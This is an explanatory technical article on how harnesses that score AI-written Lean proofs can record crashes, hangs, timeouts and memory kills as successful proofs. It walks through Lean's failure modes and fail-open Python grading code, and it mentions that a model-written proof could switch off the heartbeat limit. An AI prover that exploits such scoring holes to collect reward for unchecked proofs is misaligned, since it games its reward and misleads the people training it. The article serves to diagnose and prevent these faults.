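# Timeouts, crashes and memory exhaustion counted as successful proofs

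## How a formal proof is checked and scored

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so exact that a computer program, called a proof checker, can test every step. AI companies and university groups train language models to write such proofs by scoring their attempts. An attempt usually scores 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if it does not. Ordinary software called the harness submits each attempt to the checker, reads the output and assigns the score. Occasionally the checker gives no verdict because it runs out of time or memory, crashes, or is killed by the operating system. If the harness records a success anyway, the model gets a point for a proof that no checker accepted.

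Most of this training uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker for writing programs and proofs side by side. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman et al., 2026), a paper on a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, lists AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover, Seed-Prover and Aristotle among the AI systems that rely on Lean.

### One theorem, from text to environment

The three lines below follow an example in *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, a page on Reservoir (Lean's package index), but use different numbers in the definitions.

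```
def f : Nat := 30
def g := 9
theorem h : f + g = 39 := by exact rfl
```

The first two lines define f as 30 and g as 9. The third states a theorem, h, and everything after its `:=` is the proof. The word `by` starts a list of tactics, which are commands that build a proof step by step. This proof uses only one, `exact rfl`, where `rfl` is the rule that anything equals itself.

Lean works through the file one command at a time. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a parser first turns each command into a syntax tree. The elaborator then fills in what the source leaves unstated (that 39 is a natural number, and which kind of addition `+` stands for), runs the tactic, and unfolds f and g to find that both sides come to the same number. It outputs a proof term, a fully explicit proof in Lean's small core language.

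The kernel then checks that term against the rules of the core language. It is a small program that deliberately does little, since the elaborator has already filled the gaps and found the matches. The elaborator is large, and users extend it with their own tactics, so it will have bugs. These are mostly harmless because the kernel rejects a bad term regardless of its source. If the term passes, Lean adds h to the environment, its store of accepted declarations (named theorems and definitions), and later commands can use h.

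As it runs, Lean also logs errors, warnings and informational messages. This log is separate from the environment, and a harness can read the log without inspecting the environment.

Suppose the third line had claimed that f + g equals 40. The elaborator would reject `rfl` as a proof and log an error. When elaboration fails on part of a term, Lean can fill that part with `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof, and continue. Lean logs a warning when a person writes `sorry` by hand. Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry* explains that Lean omits this warning when it inserts `sorry` itself, because it assumes an error has already been logged.

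In both cases the placeholder becomes an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a theorem can enter the environment with an incomplete proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list for a finished proof should contain nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms; if it includes `sorryAx`, the theorem or something it depends on is incomplete. For scoring, "accepted" must therefore mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the right statement and that the proof depends on no `sorry` and no unapproved axiom.

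### From the environment to a score

Many harnesses run Lean through a REPL, a program that passes code to Lean and returns Lean's messages as structured text. For the original version of the example above, Reservoir documents a reply with two fields, neither of which contains a statement that h is proved. One lists the tactic and the goal it worked on, because the request asked for tactics. The other, `env`, is 0, a label for the resulting environment.

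The same page shows a reply to a failed proof. This reply has an `env` number and a `messages` field, which contains an entry with the severity "error" and the text "type mismatch". For a program that reads only these replies, the most obvious difference between success and failure is the error message that comes with failure.

The *verify_proof* documentation for Axiom Math's AXLE describes a strict checker that takes the theorem to be proved, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and a candidate proof. It returns a true-or-false field named `okay`, and a training pipeline can turn true into a reward of 1. In the documentation's sample reply, `okay` is false even though Lean reports no errors, because the candidate correctly proves 1 = 1 when the task was to prove 2 = 2. Xin and colleagues write that "compilation is not verification", since a file can compile in Lean without errors and still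 contain `sorry`, an unsound axiom or an altered theorem.

None of this weakens the kernel's guarantee, but the guarantee is narrow. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the evaluation of an AI prover into five steps, from the informal problem to the reported score. Only the fourth step, the kernel check, gives mathematical certainty, and it establishes only that a particular term proves a particular formal statement. Whether that statement captures the intended problem depends on the earlier steps. Lean also cannot verify that the score reflects the kernel's result, which depends on the last step.

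A proof that never reaches the kernel has no guarantee, whatever the harness reports. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed without reaching the kernel, because of a bug elsewhere in Lean. The Lean maintainers' strictest checking tool, comparator, builds a proof in a sandbox and can check it with several independently written kernels, but The Lean Language Reference still lists the correctness of comparator's "plumbing" among the things a user must trust.

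### Accepted, rejected, no verdict

A checker can accept a proof, reject it, or stop before reaching a verdict (a no-verdict run). A rejection means the checker found a fault in the proof. After a timeout, we know how long the check ran but not whether the proof is valid.

Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for Lean kernels, includes two corner-case files, of 24 and 32 kilobytes, that make version 4.35.0 of the official kernel run out of time. A checker called nano-lean accepts both files and another called tenet rejects both, so the official kernel's timeout did not indicate what another checker would decide. The arena treats either answer as tolerable on these files, which test oddities of the type theory.

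Better engineering can make runs that end without a verdict rarer, but it can't eliminate them. The Lean Language Reference acknowledges that a specially crafted input can keep Lean's type checker running forever. It reports no known cases outside deliberate attempts, and adds that in practice a check that will never finish looks the same as one that is merely slow. Whoever runs the checker therefore has to set a time limit, and some valid proofs will take longer than that to check.

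Lean Kernel Arena counts a crash or a timeout as "declined", a third outcome besides accepting or rejecting the proof, and leaves declined tests out of a checker's correctness score. The exit code, the number that a program returns to the operating system when it stops, also separates these outcomes. A code of 1 means that the proof is invalid, and 2 means that the checker declined. The arena's *Checker "always-decline"* describes a dummy checker that does nothing except exit with code 2. It exists partly so that the maintainers can test how their own software handles this result.

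Not every checker in Lean Kernel Arena distinguishes crashes from rejections. According to the arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the integration of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, reports every kind of failure as a rejection. A valid proof that crashes the program is therefore wrongly reported as rejected, but a crash cannot be reported as an acceptance.

### A grader that passes on silence

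The opposite mistake takes three lines of Python. This toy grader reads a reply from the REPL and passes any file that produced no error messages:

```
def score(reply):
    errors = [m for m in reply.get("messages", []) if m["severity"] == "error"]
    return 0 if errors else 1
```

The function finds no `messages` field in the reply for theorem h, treats the list as empty, and correctly returns 1. It finds an error in the reply with the type mismatch and correctly returns 0. It would therefore pass a test on one good proof and one bad one.

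If the Lean process dies halfway through a proof and the code waiting for the answer passes on an empty reply, `{}`, the function again finds no `messages` field and returns 1. This is a false pass, meaning a proof attempt that scores as successful although the checker accepted no valid proof. A harness is fail-open if it counts a missing result as a pass, as this one does, and fail-closed if it does not.

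The term "failing open" comes from security engineering. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as a design in which an error puts a product into a less secure state than other available states. MITRE attributes the weakness mainly to a wish to keep things running and support costs low, and warns that it gives administrators a false sense of security. The same temptation exists in a training run, since nobody wants thousands of proof checks to stop because one process died.

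Lean's own conventions make the toy grader look more reasonable than it is. A person who builds a Lean file from the command line looks for a successful build "without error messages or warnings", and The Lean Language Reference endorses that as a check on an honest proof. But the build has to succeed *and* the log has to be clean. The grader keeps half of the second condition and drops the first. (Because it ignores warnings, it also passes a proof that consists of a handwritten `sorry`. That is a separate hole, and there Lean did at least supply the evidence.)

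### Training on the score

A prover learns from this number by trying each theorem many times. In expert iteration, an early method on Lean, the model writes a batch of proofs, the successful ones are added to the training data, and the model is trained on the enlarged set before the cycle repeats. Later systems such as Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 use reinforcement learning with stronger base models and more elaborate training pipelines. The reward is still typically a binary success signal on finished proofs, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Xin and colleagues describe a typical training step as sampling and checking thousands of candidate proofs, which is too many for people to read.

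Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, set out the arithmetic of a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of proofs for the same theorem. Each proof gets a reward r, which is 1 if it passes Lean and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

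If one proof in a group of four passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passing proof has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update then makes the text of the passing proof more likely and the text of the other three less likely. The advantage formula uses only r, which is whatever value the harness recorded for each proof, and not the proof itself.

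Kim and Yun also score individual tactics, using Lean's error reports to find the first step that went wrong. Every tactic in a proof with r = 1 gets full credit, so a false pass would raise the score of each step along with the total. As written, their rule treats a timeout as a failure. Lean has 15 seconds to check each proof, and a proof still running at the limit scores 0 because only a proof that passes can score 1.

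### A different fault: the kernel accepts a falsehood

A false pass is easy to confuse with a soundness bug, in which the kernel accepts a proof of something untrue. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records a soundness bug from July 2026 that allowed a malicious metaprogram (Lean code that manipulates Lean itself) to make the kernel accept a proof of False, or of any other theorem. A harness that scored such a proof as a success would have reported the kernel's verdict correctly. A soundness bug has to be fixed in the kernel, and checking each proof with several independent kernels gives some protection in the meantime. A second kernel does not help when the harness counts an empty reply as a pass, because the second reply can be empty too.

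## How a check can end without a verdict

An empty reply is one of several forms a missing verdict can take. Sometimes Lean abandons a single theorem, logs an error and continues with the file, and the toy grader correctly scores that as a failure. Other times the Lean process dies or stops responding, and any errors it had not yet printed are lost. Lean's documentation covers its built-in limits fairly well. The best record of crashes and hangs is the Lean community's public chat, where users have posted their failures since 2018 and Lean's developers have often explained them. Many details depend on the version.

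### Heartbeats and recursion depth

Lean's own time limit counts heartbeats instead of seconds. One heartbeat is a thousand small memory allocations. *Options*, an online list of Lean's settings, gives the default for `maxHeartbeats` as 200,000 per command, or about 200 million allocations, and a value of 0 removes the limit. When Dorais (2021), in *Heartbeats*, asked when the count starts again, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura answered that it resets before each command, such as a `def` or a `theorem`. A long proof that its author splits into lemmas therefore gets a fresh allowance for each one. (Internally Lean counts single allocations, so Lean's documentation tells programmers to divide by 1,000 before comparing with the figure that users set.)

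A command that exceeds the limit produces an error. Robert (2025), in *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, posted a typical one: "(deterministic) timeout at `whnf`, maximum number of heartbeats (200000) has been reached". It appeared inside another error that began "tactic 'simp' failed", so a harness that looks for timeouts only at the start of a message would have recorded it as an ordinary failed tactic. Robert had requested a limit of one million on the command line and one billion in the file, but Lean still applied 200,000. Nobody in the thread established why. Rouquette (2025), in *RFC*, had similar trouble passing a higher limit to Lean's documentation generator. Logging the limit shown in the error message is safer than logging the one the harness requested.

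The Lean file can also change the limit. Dorais had been switching it off with the line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, and a model-written proof can contain the same line unless the harness forbids it.

A second setting, `maxRecDepth`, limits how deeply many of Lean's procedures can nest their calls. The default is 512. According to Lean's documentation, the limit is meant to prevent stack overflows, which would kill the process. Exceeding it produces the error "maximum recursion depth has been reached".

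Lean's documentation calls the heartbeat and recursion errors "runtime exceptions". Ordinary error handling inside the elaborator does not catch them, so a tactic that normally tries one method and falls back on another will not fall back after a timeout unless its author used a special function that catches these exceptions too. Otherwise, Lean catches the exception at the level of whole commands, logs it and goes on to the next command. When run from the command line, Lean finishes the file and exits with code 1, as it does after any other error. A REPL keeps running, so there is no exit code to read.

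### A true theorem that Lean does not store

van Doorn (2024), in *recover better from deterministic timeout*, posted a short file in April 2024 that shows what happens to the theorem itself. Here it is with new names:

```
def count : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n+1 => count n + 1

set_option maxHeartbeats 100 in
theorem easy : True := by
  simp [show count 1000 = 1000 from rfl]

#print easy
```

The function `count` returns its input by calling itself once for every unit. The theorem states only `True`, which is trivial to prove, but its proof gives `simp` the fact that `count 1000` equals 1000. Lean has to work through the definition of `count` to confirm that fact by `rfl`. With a limit of 100 heartbeats, it logs a deterministic timeout. The last line then tries to print the theorem, and Lean reports that `easy` is an unknown constant. If you delete the line that sets the heartbeat limit,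 the proof hits the recursion limit instead, and the theorem is still missing.

An ordinary failure ends differently. When `rfl` failed to prove that f + g equals 40, Lean could put a `sorry` in the gap and store the theorem. Van Doorn wanted Lean to do the same after a timeout, so that later theorems could still refer to the unfinished one, and learned from a comment by de Moura that it already did in simple cases. The rule about runtime exceptions probably explains the difference, since in `easy` the exception passes through the code that would have inserted the `sorry`.

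After a timeout, the theorem may be absent, or it may be present with a `sorry` inside. A harness that only looks up the theorem's name will miss the `sorry`, and one that only searches the theorem's list of axioms for `sorryAx` will find nothing if the theorem is absent.

*Options* describes a setting in newer versions of Lean, `Elab.async`, that allows elaboration on several threads at once. It is on by default in editors and on the command line, and off for programs that drive the elaborator directly, as a REPL may do. A program that turns it on must also collect messages from the background tasks, or the harness will miss timeouts that Lean has logged. Parallel elaboration can also change when a theorem enters the environment, so the file above is worth rerunning on the version of Lean the pipeline uses.

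### How Lean 3 misled its users

In Lean 3, the version most mathematicians used until 2023, a theorem could still be referred to by name after its proof timed out. Beeson (2020), in *deterministic timeout*, described errors that always pointed to the first line of a lemma. The command `#check`, which prints the statement of a named theorem, accepted the lemma, so Beeson thought it was proved and asked whether the error mattered. Reid Barton replied that `#check` does not complain about an unproved lemma, and that Lean was behaving roughly as if the proof were `sorry`.

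Barton also explained that Lean 3 checked proofs in parallel and added each statement to the environment immediately, so it could reach `#check` before it had finished checking the proof. This design also prevented one broken lemma from causing errors in everything that used it. Barton recommended `#print axioms` as the test.

Beeson returned in November with a proof that timed out on its last line in the editor, although the whole project built from the command line without a timeout message. Mario Carneiro suggested that Lean sent the finished proof to the kernel at that line, and that one of the tactics had produced a term the kernel could not finish checking. Beeson replaced every call to `ifinish`, a little-used tactic, and the timeout disappeared. The command-line build had shown no timeout because Lean 3's editor extensions set a default limit of 100,000, while the command line had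 no default limit. *feat(CI): add -T100000 to the build step in CI (#2276)* had already added the editors' limit to the automated builds of mathlib, the community's mathematics library.

Beeson thought "kernel failed to check proof" would have been a clearer message. Johan Commelin objected that the kernel might have checked the proof if given five more years.

In a different fault, Lean 3 raised no error if it reached the heartbeat limit while saving a compiled `.olean` file. These files store the results of checking so that other files can load them without repeating the work. mathlib's *chore(.github/workflows): increase olean generation timeout (#15784)* records a workaround that Ben Toner suggested. The automated build already ran Lean twice, so the maintainers raised the limit only for the second run. This gave Lean more heartbeats for saving files, while the first run still reported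 every proof that exceeded the old limit.

### Crashes

A timeout could crash early versions of Lean 4. In June 2023, Macbeth was making small edits to a file in the Lean 4 version of Mathlib when the Lean server crashed with an uncaught "heartbeat_exception" (Macbeth 2023, *timeouts*). Carneiro attributed the crash to a timeout in code that was not prepared for one. Any code can be running when the limit runs out. Macbeth got the crash on every attempt, but Scott Morrison did not get it when following the same steps on another machine. In a discussion that Yang (2023) started the same month, Carneiro called the heartbeat limit a low-level failure that code could not catch reliably. The runtime exceptions in current Lean are an improvement because the documentation now states where Lean catches them.

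Isabelle, another proof checker, has had a related problem. Blanchette (2023) reported in *Pink tactics* that a call to Isabelle's simplifier with a time limit often raised an interrupt, which stopped the larger command that had made the call.

Stack overflows are harder to contain. A program keeps track of its unfinished calls in a fixed region of memory called the stack, and when recursion fills it the process usually dies. The recursion limit catches many of these cases, but not all. Xu (2024), in *Bug causing stack overflow*, found a few lines of Lean that crashed it every time, with a different message depending on where they ran:

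- Lean's web editor reported that the server process had crashed, "likely due to a stack overflow or a bug".
- Xu's own machine usually printed "Stack overflow detected. Aborting." and sometimes named an uncaught exception.
- On Anne Baanen's Linux machine the command line printed only that "deep recursion was detected". Kevin Buzzard got this line from the command line too, and the uncaught exception from the editor.

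Baanen then ran a script that shrinks a file by deleting lines for as long as the crash persists. Some of the deletions introduced errors, but Lean crashed before it could report them. This matters for scoring proofs because a file with plain errors can produce no error messages if Lean crashes early enough.

Ordinary proofs can crash Lean. Irving (2024), in *Lots of crashes after updating to `leanprover/lean4:v4.6.0`*, reported that after the update some calls to `simp` crashed the whole Lean server in code full of constants like 2^64. Berman (2025), in *grind stack overflow*, posted a theorem of a few lines whose entire proof was `grind`, an automated tactic. The proof crashed a release candidate of Lean 4.24, and Lean's developers had fixed the fault by December 2025. A prover under training writes one-word proofs like that all the time. New versions also introduce crashes. Jovan Gerbscheid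 found a three-line definition that overflows the stack in Lean 4.9.0 but not in 4.8.0.

### Running out of memory

Lean has its own memory limit, but it is hard to rely on. *Options* lists it as `max_memory` with a default of 0, which means no limit for the heartbeat and recursion settings. Users usually set it with the `--memory` flag. Gu (2025), in *How to set max memory in Lean?*, found that the flag made Lean stop immediately with an unknown-option error. Another user saw this error on every file from version 4.19 on. A harness that passes the flag would therefore fail every proof, valid or not, after an upgrade.

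In *limiting memory used by Lean*, Dardjonova (2025) reports the same error in 4.21. Kyle Miller replied there that it was an apparent bug and that `-Dweak.max_memory` seemed to work. I would be careful with that workaround. According to Lean's error text, `weak` sets an option only if the library defines it, so the disappearance of the error does not show that a limit is in force. The only way to be sure is to run a file that should exceed the limit.

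Without a working limit, Lean commonly runs out of memory in two ways. Qian (2023), in *Debugging compile time memory overflow*, produced both with small programs that double a collection forever. With an array, Lean requested one large block, detected that the request had failed, and printed "INTERNAL PANIC: out of memory". De Moura had confirmed to Mac (2021), in *INTERNAL PANIC*, what this message means. With a linked list, which grows in small pieces, the operating system killed the process before Lean could print the message. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, noted that after such a kill the only sensible output is in the system log.

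The build log in Qian's thread shows exit code 1 after the internal panic, the same code Lean returns for a proof with an ordinary error. Unlike Lean Kernel Arena, Lean's command line has no separate code for a declined check, so only the message text distinguishes a rejected proof from a machine that was too small. How a check ends can also change between versions. According to the notes for version 4.29.1 (Lean, 2026), new checks make certain arithmetic overflows during allocation cause a crash, where previously they could corrupt memory.

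A heartbeat limit is a poor substitute for a memory limit, although heartbeats count allocations. One user asked de Moura whether 10 kilobytes per heartbeat was a fair rule, so that 16 gigabytes would allow a million heartbeats. De Moura replied in Dorais's thread that a loop that allocates and frees memory uses many heartbeats but little memory, while a program that allocates a few huge arrays uses few heartbeats but a lot of memory.

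Harnesses therefore tend to set the memory limit outside Lean. LeanDojo, a toolkit that lets Python programs interact with Lean, sets a default of 32 gigabytes in *Source code for lean_dojo.constants*. The limit has to cover every process that can start Lean. In *lean killed my machine*, Buzzard (2019) describes capping memory in the terminal used for builds after Lean 3 had frozen a 16-gigabyte computer more than once. This worked until the editor, which the cap did not cover, recompiled some files and froze the computer again.

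### Exit codes and signals

When the operating system or another program stops a process, it does so by sending a signal, and every signal has a number. By convention a Unix shell then reports an exit code of 128 plus that number:

| Signal | Usual cause | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (abort) | the program stopped itself after a fatal error | 134 |
| 9 (kill) | a forced stop that the program cannot catch | 137 |
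| 11 (segmentation fault) | access to invalid memory, including some stack overflows | 139 |
| 15 (terminate) | a request to shut down | 143 |

Python's `subprocess` module writes the same information as a negative number, so a kill appears as −9.

In *Lean error codes (e.g. code 139)*, Goens (2024) reports that Lean 4.7.0 exited with code 139 and no explanation. Goens had started Lean through its build tool, Lake, which hid the message about the segmentation fault. Running Lean directly showed the message. Julian Berman warned in the same thread that a program can also set an exit code above 128 itself, so such a code is only a strong hint that a signal killed the program.

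Exit code 137 shows that something sent the kill signal, but the reason has to be found in the system log or the memory counters. People often read the code as "out of memory", and they are usually right. In *Builds constantly killed with exit code 137*, a thread on the forum of the web host Netlify, the log ends with the word "Killed" and that code, and the user suspects memory. But an Appwrite user who described the same code in *Web Developer* had recorded memory throughout. Shortly before one failure, the build was using about 573 megabytes of an allowed 4 gigabytes, and the system's counter of memory kills stood at zero. The failures came about 25 minutes into the build, which looks more like a time limit to me.

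### Timeouts, lost machines and hangs

The harness itself often sends that signal. Most harnesses set a wall-clock timeout, a limit on elapsed time. The example in the documentation for Axiom's *comparator* service allows 120 seconds and 4,096 megabytes. When the time is up, the harness kills Lean before it can log an error. The environment is lost too, because it exists only in the process's memory. A REPL that dies loses every numbered environment it was holding for later requests. On a timeout, Python's `subprocess.run` kills the program and raises its own exception, so the calling code receives no exit code, while the Unix `timeout` command returns 124.

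A harness can also cancel a check from inside Lean by asking the elaborator to stop. Lean's documentation classes the resulting interrupt as an internal exception, which users are not meant to see, so a cancelled check can't be relied on to produce an error message.

Sometimes a check ends because the whole machine becomes unavailable. Cloud companies sell spare capacity at a discount on condition that they can take it back at short notice, and large training runs often spread their proof checks over such machines. When the company reclaims a machine (called preemption), it stops all the workers, the parallel processes running checks there. Unless there is time to send results elsewhere, the harness gets only a broken connection, with no message or exit code.

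A hung REPL leaves even less information, because its process is still running and has no exit code. In *How to quickly run a lean file?*, Shan (2025) was checking model-written proofs for miniF2F, a set of competition problems. On two machines, the REPL sometimes accepted the command `import Mathlib` and never replied, though it answered `#check 1+1`. Auguste Poiroux, who maintains a Python interface to the REPL, knew of only one cause for such a freeze, a shortage of memory, but Shan's remote machine had plenty. Reinstalling Lean's version manager seemed to fix the problem, and the thread ends without a diagnosis.

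Lean 3 could also fail without reporting an error. Buzzard (2018), in *lean failing quietly*, restarted it on a 350-line file and saw the progress bars appear and then vanish. Lean produced no errors or messages, and no output from any `#check`. Buzzard had been getting frequent errors about "excessive memory consumption" before that, and would have preferred those to silence.

A Lean program can also go wrong and still end with a success code. After a call to `panic!`, Lean normally substitutes a default value and continues running the program. (The "internal panic" after a failed allocation does stop it.) Suomela (2024), in *lean 4 and panics*, wrote a program that read past the end of an array, tried to parse "bad" as a number and called `panic!`. It printed "all good, got result 0" and terminated successfully. Setting the environment variable `LEAN_ABORT_ON_PANIC=1` makes the program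 crash instead, sometimes with no message. Continuing after a panic does not cause the kernel to accept a bad proof, but it makes exit code 0 weak evidence that the parts of a harness written in Lean, such as the REPL, worked.

### Why heartbeats repeat and seconds do not

A proof that takes 10 seconds to check on an idle machine passes under a 15-second limit. During training, dozens of workers share the machine, and if the worker checking this proof gets half its usual processor time, the check needs 20 seconds and the harness kills it. A heartbeat limit, which counts allocations, would have given the same result both times because the number of allocations is the same. A reply to Ericson (2020) in *What is a deterministic timeout* reproduces Lean 3's help text, which describes the allocation limit as "a deterministic way of interrupting long running tasks". Slow hardware has the same effect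 as a busy machine. On Shan's computer, importing Mathlib took more than a minute when it worked at all, which is longer than many harnesses allow for the entire check.

Heartbeat counts are repeatable only if everything else stays the same. In the thread that Beeson started, Kevin Lacker objected to the word "deterministic", because forgetting to download the library's precompiled files could make a good proof time out. Carneiro answered that the result is a deterministic function of Lean's inputs, which include those files. Small variations may remain. Mathlib has a tool that counts the heartbeats a theorem uses (around 51 for the fact that 42 = 6 × 7), and it includes a function for the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of a list of counts. A proof that finishes just under the limit could exceed it after an upgrade.

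A heartbeat limit is also not enough on its own. Ullrich told Aniva (2024) that it works only if the running code calls `Core.checkSystem` often enough, since that is where Lean compares the count with the limit. Code that loops without calling it can run indefinitely. A harness needs a wall-clock limit for such cases, and it helps to set that limit high enough that slow but legitimate proofs reach the heartbeat limit first and end with an error message that names the cause.

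### The endings side by side

An asterisk marks behaviour that is known to depend on the version of Lean.

| Ending | Trigger | Error message | Theorem in the environment | Exit code | Output left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat limit | One command passes 200,000 heartbeats (default) | "(deterministic) timeout", sometimes inside another error* | Absent, or stored with `sorry`* | 1 from the command line; none from a REPL, which keeps running* | Messages for the whole file |
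| Recursion limit | Calls nest more than 512 deep (default) | "maximum recursion depth has been reached" | Absent in the 2024 example* | As for the heartbeat limit | Messages for the whole file |
| Lean's memory limit | Memory use passes `max_memory`, if the setting works* | "excessive memory consumption" in Lean 3* | No finished proof | Test on the version in use* | Possibly nothing, as in 2018* |
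| Failed allocation | The system refuses Lean's request for memory | "INTERNAL PANIC: out of memory", as plain text | Lost with the process | 1 | Text printed before the panic |
| Stack overflow | Recursion fills the stack | One of several texts, or none* | Lost with the process | Usually 134 or 139* | Text printed before the crash; later errors never appear |
| Wall-clock timeout | The harness's limit in seconds runs out | None from Lean | Lost if the harness kills the process | 137 (−9 in Python), 143, or 124 from `timeout`; often never collected | Text printed before the kill |
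| Memory kill | The operating system runs short, or the process passes an outside limit | None from Lean; an entry in the system log | Lost with the process | 137 | Text printed before the kill |
| Preempted machine | The cloud company takes the machine back | None | Lost with the machine | Usually none arrives | Only what had already left the machine |
| REPL hang | Often unknown; low memory is one cause | None | Out of reach | None until something kills the process | Nothing for the current request |

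## How scoring code turns a missing result into a pass

A check that crashes, hangs or is killed usually leaves no error message. A lot of scoring code looks only for error messages, so it passes these runs even if nobody intended it to.

### "No error was found" is true of an empty list

A statement about every item in a list is true if the list is empty. Python follows this convention, so `all([])` returns `True` and `any([])` returns `False`. "None of the messages is an error" is therefore true for a clean proof and also for a run that ended before it could send a message.

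These lines run the toy grader's `score` function, which treats a missing `messages` field as an empty list, on four replies from a REPL:

```
mismatch = {"severity": "error", "data": "type mismatch"}

print(score({"env": 0}))                          # normal success: 1
print(score({"env": 1, "messages": [mismatch]}))  # normal error: 0
print(score({}))                                  # empty reply: 1
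print(score({"message": "unknown environment"}))  # notice in another field: 1
```

The last two results are false passes. In the fourth reply, the failure notice is in a field called `message`, but the grader reads only `messages`.

The REPL's format makes both mistakes easy to make. In Morrison's (2023) source code, the REPL writes the `messages` field only if there is at least one message, so a successful reply can contain only an `env` number. Every grader therefore has to handle a missing `messages` field, and the toy grader's `reply.get("messages", [])` is the natural way to do it. When the REPL cannot carry out a request at all, it sends a different structure whose only field is `message`.

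A restart is one likely trigger. If the REPL crashes and the harness starts a new one, the next request may cite an environment that was lost with the old process. The new REPL can't run the proof without that environment, so it returns only a failure notice. The toy grader would then pass every later proof that cites the lost environment's number, even if the proof was wrong.

A lost reply has no `env` number, so the presence of one is better evidence than the absence of errors, but it shows only that the REPL finished a command. In Aniva's thread, a user imported part of Mathlib and got `{"env": 0}` with no error. The user then looked up a theorem, and the REPL reported an unknown constant, although Lean had found the theorem after the same import from the command line. The user blamed the way they had installed the REPL.

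AXLE's replies have a similar split. According to Axiom Math's *Tool Troubleshooting*, a timeout or a memory failure appears at the top level of the reply, with the type `LeanTimeout` or `LeanResourceExceeded`. The compiler's own messages are in `lean_messages`, where an empty `errors` list means that the code compiles. Axiom's Python client raises an exception for the top-level errors. A harness that calls the web service directly, and reads only `lean_messages` with an empty list as the default, would treat a timeout as code that compiles. (AXLE's simpler tool, `check`, also reports `okay` as true for a proof that contains `sorry`, and names the offending theorem in a separate field.)

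In the REPL's tactic mode, where a program sends one tactic at a time, an empty list of goals indicates success. According to Reservoir, the reply to a finished proof contains a new state number and `"goals": []`, meaning that nothing remains to be proved. The test `if not reply.get("goals")` accepts that reply, but it also accepts `{}`, which has no `goals` field. Morrison's code always writes the field, even when the list is empty, so a grader can and should require it. Even then, the reply does not include an environment containing the theorem, because according to Reservoir's page, nothing can currently be done with a completed proof state.

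People reason the same way when they read Lean's output by eye. Grechuk (2025), in *Understanding output of Lean web interface*, describes a proof that the AI system Aristotle produced after about 30 hours. Lean's web editor showed "No goal" and 36 messages, and Grechuk asked whether "No goal" was enough to conclude that the code compiled.

### Exception handlers and stale flags

An empty reply often comes from the harness itself:

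```
try:
    reply = run_lean(proof, timeout=60)
except Exception:
    reply = {}
```

The toy grader counts `{}` as a pass, so every timeout, crash and broken connection that returns this default passes too. The same default would be harmless in a program that only displays Lean's messages. Catching `Exception` also hides mistakes in `run_lean`, such as a misspelled field name, because it covers nearly every error.

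A success flag can do the same without any empty reply:

```
passed = True
try:
    reply = run_lean(proof, timeout=60)
    if has_errors(reply):
        passed = False
except TimeoutError:
    print("timed out")
```

When the time runs out, Python jumps straight to the last line, and `passed` is still `True`. This version is harder to spot in an audit because the log contains "timed out", so a reader would reasonably assume the harness had counted the attempt as a failure.

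LeanInteract, a Python interface to the REPL, does most of this well. The code in its *Lean Servers* raises a `TimeoutError` when Lean does not answer in time and a `ConnectionAbortedError` when the server closes unexpectedly. It also converts a reply whose only key is `message` into a separate type, `LeanError`. These precautions matter because the package's `has_errors` function uses the same empty-list test, defined as `any(...)` over the messages, and is safe only if no missing reply reaches it. Another function, `lean_code_is_valid`, allows `sorry` unless the caller turns that off, so by default it can accept an incomplete proof as valid.

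The sample program in LeanInteract's *Basic Usage* sends invalid Lean code and prints "Command succeeded", followed by a reply that contains an error. "Succeeded" means only that the REPL returned a reply, which may contain errors, as a comment in the sample notes. The sample also catches every exception, prints it and continues. This is fine for a demonstration, but it causes errors if someone pastes the code into a loop over many proofs and scores `response` at the end of each iteration. A timeout raises an exception before `response` is assigned, so `response` still holds the reply to the previous proof, and the proof that timed out gets that proof's score. If 30% of proofs pass, roughly 30% of timeouts will be counted as passes too.

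A proof can also be scored as a success because a different proof crashed. Xin and colleagues list crash propagation between requests as a risk of systems that run several requests in one process. A proof that exhausts the memory can take down a shared process, and any other proof awaiting a result from that process may not get one.

### Ignored exit codes and searches for "error"

Python's `subprocess.run` returns normally after a program fails or is killed by a signal, unless the caller adds `check=True`. The result includes the exit code, but the caller can ignore it. Shell pipelines can also hide failures. The command `lean proof.lean | tee log.txt` saves a copy of Lean's output, but by default its exit code is that of `tee`, so Lean can crash with code 139 while the pipeline returns 0.

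Scoring code that checks the exit code can still pass a process that hasn't finished. Python stores the exit code as `None` while a process is running. The test `if process.returncode: return 0` is meant to give a score of 0 when the exit code isn't zero, but `if` treats `None` the same way as zero, so when a process hangs, the scoring code continues to the line that returns 1.

Searching the output for the word "error" is less reliable still. The word does not appear in "INTERNAL PANIC: out of memory", the shell's "Killed" or "Stack overflow detected. Aborting." Programs usually send such messages to standard error, a separate channel from ordinary output, so a harness that captures only ordinary output gets an empty string. The search can also fail a valid proof, for instance when Lean prints a harmless warning about a theorem named `error_bound`.

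The absence of a memory warning also doesn't show that a job had enough memory. Certora's *Out of memory problems* describes a warning that the Certora Prover, a verifier for blockchain programs, issues when free memory drops too low. A job can run out of memory without triggering this warning, for example when a single request for memory is larger than the warning threshold.

### Results left over from an earlier run

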